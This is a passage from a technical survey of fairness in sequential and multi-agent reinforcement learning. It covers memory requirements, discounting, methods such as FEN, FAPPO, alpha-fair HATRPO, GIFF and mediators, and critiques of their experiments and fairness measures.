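These standards require memory because the current state may not show what each party has already received. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough to track the status if and only if the status has finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine can determine the current one from the history. A finite-state machine can record who received the last doughnut, but it can't always determine which of two children has had more so far. That question has only three possible answers, but one child's lead can grow without limit. In practice, runs end, so the controller can store the totals.

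An agent with more memory has more situations to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this problem by reusing each experience. If a shop gives a doughnut to customer 3 when the totals are (4, 2, 1), the algorithm can calculate what the new totals and reward would have been if the totals had started at (5, 3, 2), and learn from that case too.

FairQCM was tested in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. The score was a form of Nash welfare added up over 100 steps. FairQCM scored higher than methods that stored the totals without inventing extra cases, and higher than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation with two groups of two applicants, where the bank had to give both groups equal numbers of loans while making a profit of at least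 10%. Both tests are small, and they measure expected welfare because each policy's score is averaged over runs.

### Whole lives or moments

Philosophers have a similar dispute about equality between people. On the most common view, equality depends on how well people's lives go as a whole. Someone who is poor at 20 and rich at 60 can be equal to someone who is rich at 20 and poor at 60, because a later benefit can compensate a person for their own earlier hardship.

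Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in 1989. He imagined a feudal society in which nobles and peasants regularly swap places. Everyone's life is equally good overall, but at any time some people live in comfort while others serve them. If this is objectionable, equality between whole lives is not enough.

Larry Temkin's 1993 book *Inequality* distinguishes between comparing people's complete lives, what they have at the same time, and what they have at the same stage of life. The third comparison matters when agents join at different times. Suppose every taxi driver earns 10 in their first month of work and 20 in their second, and one driver starts a month after another. In the later driver's first month, that driver earns 10 while the other earns 20, but their careers are equal at each stage and as a whole.

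Comparing people only at the same moment ignores what each received before. If country A has had all the vaccine so far, equal shipments from now on will never let country B catch up. Comparing running totals avoids this problem, but it treats a late dose as full compensation for an early one.

Whether an agent's total return is a reasonable measure of fairness depends on the good being distributed. A worker whose pay arrives late can borrow in the meantime, so the yearly total may be a reasonable measure. But a vaccine that arrives after the outbreak doesn't undo an infection. For medicine, food or pain relief, a designer therefore has more reason to check fairness during the run, or to include the harm of waiting in the rewards.

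### Discounting

Discounting makes an agent's total return depend on when its rewards arrive. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the plan that serves A first gives A 38,000 discounted doses and B 31,000, while equal shipments give each 34,000. The gap depends on the discount factor, so a number that engineers often choose for mathematical convenience becomes part of the definition of fairness. At 0.9, an agent who waits ten steps needs 2.9 times as much reward to match one rewarded immediately.

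Agents may also discount at different rates, for example when one needs help now and another can wait. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that even maximizing a weighted sum of their returns then requires memory.

His example is a person who chooses between work and play at every step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. We can think of work and play as two agents whose values the controller adds up.

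| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But a controller that plans afresh at each step faces the same choice every time, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. No policy without memory can be worth more than 3.00, even if it randomises, because the controller has to keep track of whether it has already played.

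Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined ranking of policies follows the usual rules for choices under risk, ranks two policies equally whenever all the agents do, and doesn't change as time passes. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Today, the controller counts tomorrow's values as w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂, but without memory it will use w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ again tomorrow. The two formulas rank all possible futures the same way only if γ₁ = γ₂.

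The solution is to multiply each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor after every step, which requires storing one extra number per agent. In the example, the weight of play falls to 5/9 of the weight of work after one step. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 5/9 ≈ 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 for working, so the controller keeps to its plan.

The drawback is that impatient agents lose almost all their influence. After ten steps, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. An agent who cares little about the distant future has no reason to object at the start, but may well object later, when that future has become the present. The same is true if different people fill the role over time, such as successive generations. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period, because the preferences at the start determine everything that follows.

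As a compromise, he suggests that the controller either reset the weights every N steps or let them drift gradually back towards the agents' current preferences, which he calls historical discounting. In a version of the example where the person slowly comes to value occasional play, strict commitment to the first plan means playing once and then working forever. Judged from the first step, this is worth 3.20. With a moderate drift, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.11. With no commitment, the person plays for the first five steps and then every tenth step, and the value falls to 2.64.

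## Many learning agents: methods and experiments

A controller that solves a convex program observes the whole state and sets every action. Cars, phones or robots that learn for themselves may have no such controller. Each agent then has its own policy and often observes only its surroundings. It must also learn how its actions affect the returns of other agents, whose policies change as they learn.

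### What agents lose without a controller

Suppose two phones share a radio channel. A phone gets a reward of 1 when it transmits alone, and neither gets anything when both transmit. A controller that tosses a coin at every step to choose which phone transmits gives each an average of ½. If the phones decide independently and transmit with probabilities x and y, they average x(1 − y) and y(1 − x), and the best equal outcome is ¼ each. The phones can achieve (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not the mixture (½, ½), so the set of achievable values is no longer convex. With a shared clock, these two phones could take turns and average ½ each.

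Independent agents also lack information about each other. An agent that has collected 10 units can't determine from its own rewards whether the others have 2 or 20, and therefore whether fairness requires it to collect less. So most methods let agents share information, at least during training.

### From FEN to FAPPO

FEN, which Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu introduced in 2019, replaces each agent's reward with

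(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here uᵢ is agent i's average reward so far, ū is the mean of these averages across agents, c is the highest possible reward per step, and ε is a small constant. The numerator grows with the group's mean reward, and the denominator grows as uᵢ moves away from ū in either direction. Agents can estimate ū by "gossip", repeatedly averaging their estimates with those of their neighbours. Each agent uses the new reward to choose among several simpler policies, one of which is trained on the agent's original reward.

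This reward can encourage levelling down. Suppose c = 4, ε = 0.1, and two agents average 3 and 1. The formula gives each agent 0.83. If the better-off agent's average drops to 1, each gets 2.5, although neither agent's average has risen. This may help to explain why FEN produced both small gaps and low rewards in La Malfa and colleagues' berry game.

The reward also depends on the past, so the same action in the same state can earn different amounts. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) criticise such rewards in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* because the standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and actions.

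SOTO, from Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues in 2021, maximises a welfare function. Each agent has a self-oriented network, which learns to raise the agent's own return, and a team-oriented network, which learns to raise everyone's welfare and uses information about other agents. Early in training, the agent mostly follows the self-oriented network, because agents that can't yet earn returns have nothing to distribute. It then gradually shifts to following the team-oriented network.

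*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses a simpler design. In its FAPPO algorithm, each agent learns with ordinary PPO, and the agents with the lowest returns get the largest weights, as in generalised Gini welfare. A variant, AT-FAPPO, adds an attention mechanism that lets agents share information during training.

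Siddique and colleagues tested both methods on three agents moving randomly around a grid of ten squares, and on ten agents chasing three ghosts. An agent that catches a ghost becomes bigger and faster, so early luck leads to more success later. Both produced higher total rewards and less inequality than FEN, SOTO and four standard algorithms. They suggest that FEN and SOTO did badly on the grid because these methods rely on information from neighbours.

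It isn't clear why FAPPO works. Its formulas assume that each agent's return depends only on that agent's policy, and they approximate the agent's own reward with the team's. The weights make agents with lower returns learn in larger steps, but they give an agent with higher returns no direct incentive to leave ghosts for the others.

### Alpha-fair trust-region learning

Xu and colleagues look for a way to maximise alpha-fair welfare without agents undoing each other's progress. All agents have the same goal,

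J = E[ Σᵢ U(νᐩVᵢ) ], with νᐩVᵢ = ν + Vᵢ(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state, U is the alpha-fair function, and ν is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

Agent j's advantage, Aⱼ(s, a) = Qⱼ(s, a) − Vⱼ(s), measures how much better than usual the agent does when the group takes the joint action a. The "fair advantage" combines these numbers:

A_F(s, a) = Σⱼ Aⱼ(s, a) / (ν + Vⱼ(s₀))^α.

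Suppose two agents have values of 8 and 2, and a joint action would give the first agent 3 more than usual and the second 1 less. If we ignore ν, the action's fair advantage is 2 at α = 0, −0.125 at α = 1 and −0.2 at α = 2. Policy gradients for a central controller use the same weights. The weights depend on the agents' values at the start of the run, so the agents have to remember where the run began.

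An agent's advantage is calculated as if the others keep their current policies. Suppose two agents are picking apples beside a polluted river, and it would be best if one of them cleaned the river. Cleaning has a positive advantage for each agent, but if both switch at once, nobody picks apples. Xu and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, in random order. Once the first agent switches to cleaning, the second takes this into account and keeps picking. The method works because the fair advantage of a joint action is exactly the sum of one term per agent, each calculated given the choices of the agents before it.

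At each update, an agent maximises its own term minus a penalty for changing its policy. The penalty is a constant C times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An agent that finds no worthwhile change keeps its policy. Xu and colleagues prove that welfare never falls from one round of these updates to the next, that it converges, and that every policy the process approaches is a Nash equilibrium.

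One step in the equilibrium proof relies on the false assumption that the estimated gain from a new policy, calculated over the states that the old policy visits, is never smaller than the true gain. In the earlier two-step problem, where a policy is worth xy, moving from x = y = ½ to x = y = 1 adds ¾, but the estimate is ½. The conclusion still holds because, at such a limit, no change by a single agent has a positive fair advantage in any state, including those the new policy visits.

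The equilibrium applies to a game in which every agent wants to maximise welfare, J. No agent can raise welfare by changing its policy alone, but two agents might raise it by changing together. For example, suppose two agents each get 1 when both use channel A, 2 when both use channel B, and nothing otherwise. Both using A is then an equilibrium. An agent might also be able to raise its own return by abandoning the common goal.

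The guarantee allows only very small policy changes because C is large. For example, C is about 87,000 with two agents, α = 1, γ = 0.9, ν = 0.1 and advantages of up to 1. The practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, instead apply a fixed limit or clip to each change, so the proof doesn't cover them. They also need estimates of every agent's values during training, and the theory requires every agent to see the full state.

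### Apples and a dirty river

Xu and colleagues tested these versions in two games where individual and collective interests conflict. In CommonHarvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too many can destroy the supply. In CleanUp, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, but an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. The games lasted 500 steps and used grids of 22 × 16 and 28 × 19 squares.

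The main measures were the total number of apples eaten and the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents eat the same number. The paper shows both only as learning curves. In CommonHarvest, agents trained with the fair methods ate slightly more apples than agents trained with the same algorithms to maximise the sum, and their Gini index was lower. Under all the methods, agents learned to keep apples growing until step 500. In CleanUp, the fair methods again gave a lower Gini index, but agents ate hardly any more apples. Agents cleaned about 200 times per run under every algorithm, so the fairer results did not come from more cleaning overall.

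The theoretical guarantee brought no clear practical benefit. Fair MAPPO, an earlier algorithm from the same team, has no such guarantee, but it matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures in CommonHarvest and seemed to do better than the new methods in CleanUp. The shaded bands around the curves show variation within a stretch of training, not between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

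A larger α usually lowered the Gini index, but training became unstable when α was above 1. With ν = 0.1, an agent with a value of 0 gets 10 times the weight of one with a value of 10 when α = 0.5, and about 1,000 times the weight when α = 1.5. The group's learning then depends almost entirely on its least successful agent, and if that agent explores badly, everyone's updates become erratic.

### Adjusting decisions after training

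Retraining a system whenever its fairness goal changes is expensive. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, leave the trained agents as they are and change how a central arbitrator divides resources among them. Each agent reports its action value Q for each option, and the arbitrator would normally choose the feasible allocation with the highest sum. Their method, GIFF, replaces Q with

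(1 − β) · Q + β · (ΔF + δ · correction),

where β sets the weight on fairness and δ the size of the correction.

ΔF is how much a fairness measure F would rise if the agent's total so far increased by Q. Suppose F is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' totals, two agents have received 9 and 1, and a resource would add 1 to either agent's total. ΔF is then 0.11 for the richer agent and 0.69 for the poorer one. The correction takes the difference between an agent's ΔF and the average gain in F if other agents took the resource instead, and multiplies it by how much better the option is for the agent than its worst option.

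The correction is essential in a test where four agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and every handover wastes a step. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100. Constant swapping yields a total of 50, and the best equal plan gives each agent 24. Without the correction, no agent ever gives up the job, because keeping it always raises F. With the correction and suitable settings, GIFF found a plan that gives each agent close to 24. Kumar and Yeoh found those settings by trying many combinations on the same task.

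Another experiment simulated 1,000 vehicles serving real ride requests in Manhattan. For a given share of requests served, GIFF distributed trips more evenly among drivers than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. One version of the earlier method distributed trips less evenly with a high weight on fairness than with none.

In a third test, GIFF assigned households to homelessness services. For 90% of the 38 ways of grouping households, it reduced the Gini index of the groups' risks of becoming homeless again by 60%. This index can fall when risks rise in the safer groups, so Kumar and Yeoh also track how much the total risk increases.

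Adding up the agents' separate gains in F provably never overstates the true gain for several common measures, provided that payoffs never fall and the Q-values are exact. The second condition is hard to meet because the Q-values predict returns under the old way of allocating resources, and they become less accurate once the arbitrator starts to favour different agents.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the trained policy of a single controller. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated effect on Gini welfare, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A separate network learns these effects from runs of the original policy with some random actions added.

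In one experiment, a robot harvests four crops, and fairness means balancing the rewards from each.

| Method | Total reward | Coefficient of variation | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, reweighted after training | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52 | 203 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, apparently scaled here so that 1 means one crop earns everything. Reweighting lowers it, but the worst-off crop still earns almost nothing. Retraining on Gini welfare gives that crop a real share, and the total is 31% lower than with ordinary PPO. Reweighting raises the total, which is surprising because ordinary PPO was already trained to maximise it, so ordinary PPO's policy must have been far from the best one.

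One likely reason for the small improvement is that the network estimates what happens if the old policy chooses every action after the next one, and the old policy immediately returns to the crop it usually chooses. Reweighting worked better in a simulation with two endangered species, where it produced the most equal populations of all the methods tested.

### How much altruism cooperation needs

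In most of these methods, a designer decides what the agents want. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, the paper that introduced Fair MAPPO, study how much agents need to care about each other. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + λ · Σ log Vⱼ, summed over all other agents j.

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, while agents with λ = 1 all maximise Nash welfare.

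Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Cooperation is stable when the defector's gain is no larger than λ times the other player's loss, both measured in logarithms. This requires

λ ≥ log(4/3) / log(3/1) ≈ 0.26.

With ordinary returns instead of logarithms, λ would have to be at least 0.5. Logarithms help because they give more weight to the fall from 3 to 1 than to the rise from 3 to 4.

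Mutual defection, however, is also stable for every λ below 1. A player who starts cooperating alone lowers their own payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other player's from 2 to 4. The loss and the gain are equal in logarithms, but the player gives less weight to the other's gain. Moderate altruism can therefore sustain cooperation, but it does not guarantee that learning agents will reach it.

In a version of CleanUp with seven agents and 100 steps, each agent saw only an 11 × 11 window around itself. Agents that maximised Nash welfare ate about 120 apples per run by the end of training. Agents that maximised the sum of returns ate about 40, with a Gini index near 0.8, because two agents ate while the others cleaned or did nothing.

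The second group failed to learn its own objective, since 120 is a higher sum than 40. The result therefore doesn't show that Nash welfare is a better objective than the sum for maximising the total. Xu and colleagues explain that when each agent's reward includes what six others earn, it is a poor indication of whether the agent's own action was useful. Dividing by the agents' values reduces this noise. In their later tests with stronger algorithms for maximising the sum, the fair methods' lead in total apples almost disappeared in CleanUp.

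With Fair MAPPO, agents collected the most apples at λ = 0.7, while total apples and the Gini index were both worst at λ = 1. The group therefore did better when agents gave extra weight to their own returns than when they maximised group welfare directly. At λ = 0.2, they coordinated too little on cleaning. Xu and colleagues note that apples were plentiful for seven agents, so the test did not include real scarcity.

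### Why a self-interested agent might accept fairness

A company that trains its own agent has no reason to choose a high λ if a selfish agent would earn it more. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) instead gives selfish agents an incentive to act fairly. In the paper's games, one agent leads in each round and the others respond. A mediator chooses the leader and tries to maximise the lowest return.

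In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who cooperates gets 2 and the follower gets 1. A leader who defects gets 3 and the follower gets −2. The table shows the totals for two players over four rounds.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always leads and defects | 12 | −8 |
| Players take turns to lead, and defect | 2 | 2 |
| Players take turns to lead, and cooperate | 6 | 6 |

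The mediator keeps track of what each player has earned and can pass over a leader who has taken too much. A leader gains 1 immediately by defecting, but loses at least 1 for each later turn as leader that it misses. The mediator can't use this threat in the last round, and if players expect defection in that round, they have less reason to cooperate earlier. The mediator can therefore also transfer rewards between players at the end of the game.

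Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared their mediator with fixed, alternating and elected leaders in games with two and four players. The mediator achieved the highest minimum return. It reached the best possible minimum in a version of chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Without the final transfers, leaders learned to act fairly in every round except the last.

In another game, leaders chose between resources that gave them a reward of 5 and a follower 1, and resources that gave each a reward of 4. When every leader had a selfish option, only the full method consistently led them to choose the equal one.

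The followers in these games always choose the action that is best for them immediately, and the convergence proof assumes that everyone knows the game's rules and rewards. The mediator also needs the power to take rewards away, so fair behaviour depends partly on enforcement, although choosing leaders provides most of the incentive.

Whether selfish players would agree to have a mediator depends on what they would get without one. Players who would otherwise take turns defecting each gain 4 from having a mediator. A player who would otherwise always lead loses 6, and would refuse if it could. Agreement to other fair policies also depends on the alternative. In Zhang and Shah's production line, every work cell gains from joining the max-min policy. But if job 1 could earn 2 per turn on a machine of its own, it would reject a max-min share worth 0.8. Selfish agents will stay with a fair policy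 only if each does at least as well under it as it could by leaving, or if somebody can prevent them from leaving.

### Do the measures match the objectives?

The experiments often measure something different from what the agents learned to maximise.

| Method | Objective | Fairness measures reported | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPPO | Gini welfare | Coefficient of variation, lowest and highest return | 10 agents |
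| Alpha-fair HATRPO and HAPPO | Alpha-fair welfare | Gini index | Two grid games |
| Fair MAPPO | Own and others' log values | Gini index | 7 agents |
| Mediator | Lowest return | Lowest return | 4 agents |
| GIFF | Total and a chosen fairness measure | Variance or Gini index, among others | 1,000 vehicles |
| Reweighting | Gini welfare | Coefficient of variation, lowest and highest return, Gini welfare | 4 crops |

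The Gini index is the average gap between two agents' returns divided by twice the mean return. Like the coefficient of variation and the index that Speicher and colleagues use, it doesn't measure the total return, so returns of (1, 1) score better than (4, 2). It therefore helps to report the total as well. For one set of weights, generalised Gini welfare equals the mean return times 1 minus the Gini index. In the seven-agent version of CleanUp, a total of 120 apples with a Gini index of 0.2 would give a welfare of 13.7, compared with 1.1 for 40 apples and an index of 0.8.

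Neither of the two papers by Xu and colleagues reports alpha-fair welfare, and it can't be calculated from the total and the Gini index. Their results therefore don't show whether training with α = 1.5 produced the highest welfare for α = 1.5.

Measured inequality also depends on whether returns are averaged across runs first. An agent may eat the most apples in one run, because it starts next to them, and the fewest in the next. A Gini index calculated for each run shows inequality here, even if all agents have the same expected return. The objective J lies between fairness in expectation and fairness in each run, because it averages returns over everything that happens after the start but applies the welfare function separately for each starting position.

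The tests are also small. Only GIFF was tested with hundreds of agents, and it relies on a central arbitrator. The papers report no tests with more than ten agents for methods in which agents learn separate policies. All the agents were simulated.

### Searching for unfair runs

Good average results can hide runs in which one agent gets almost nothing. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such runs using Jain's index,

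(x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²)),

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward in the run. The index is 1 when all agents get the same and 1/N when one agent gets everything. It equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the ordinary coefficient of variation, so the two measures always rank runs in the same way.

The experiments used two standard algorithms, IQL and QMIX, which train agents without regard to fairness, in three games with three agents each. A run failed if its fairness index was at or below 0.8, or 0.67 in a foraging game. An index of 0.67 means, for example, that two agents share the reward and the third gets nothing. The table shows the average number of failures each search method found with a stated budget of 18,000 runs.

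| Game and algorithm | Random testing | FairTest |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 1,055 |
| Predator and prey, IQL | 883 | 4,523 |
| Predator and prey, QMIX | 433 | 1,931 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 19,403 |

Random testing varies the starting positions and adds some randomness to the agents' actions. About 0.5% of these runs failed in the navigation game, but 26% failed in the foraging game. These rates depend partly on the failure thresholds, which Wang and Xie chose after looking at random runs of the same policies.

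FairTest uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects promising runs and creates variants of them. For example, it returns to a recorded moment, changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets them continue. It chooses candidates by predicting which runs will be unfair and looking for moments when agents are nearly indifferent between actions. In the predator and prey game, this screening roughly quadrupled the number of failures found.

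The comparison with random testing probably overstates FairTest's advantage, because the budget can't include all of FairTest's runs. In the foraging game, FairTest reports more failures than the budget has runs. It runs 7,500 candidates at the start of each of its three rounds, which already makes 22,500 runs.

Jain's index also causes problems in the predator and prey game, where each predator's reward is minus its distance from the prey. Totals of −1, −2 and −3 give an index of 0.86, but totals of −101, −102 and −103 give almost 1. A team can therefore appear fairer by staying further from the prey.

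A failed run doesn't necessarily violate value-based fairness, because the agents can still have equal expected returns, as when they toss a coin for a prize. Failures count against a policy's value-based fairness only if the same agents tend to lose, but Wang and Xie count unfair runs without reporting which agents lost. They also didn't test policies trained to be fair, so it is unknown how often policies trained with methods such as SOTO or α-fair HATRPO would fail under the same search.
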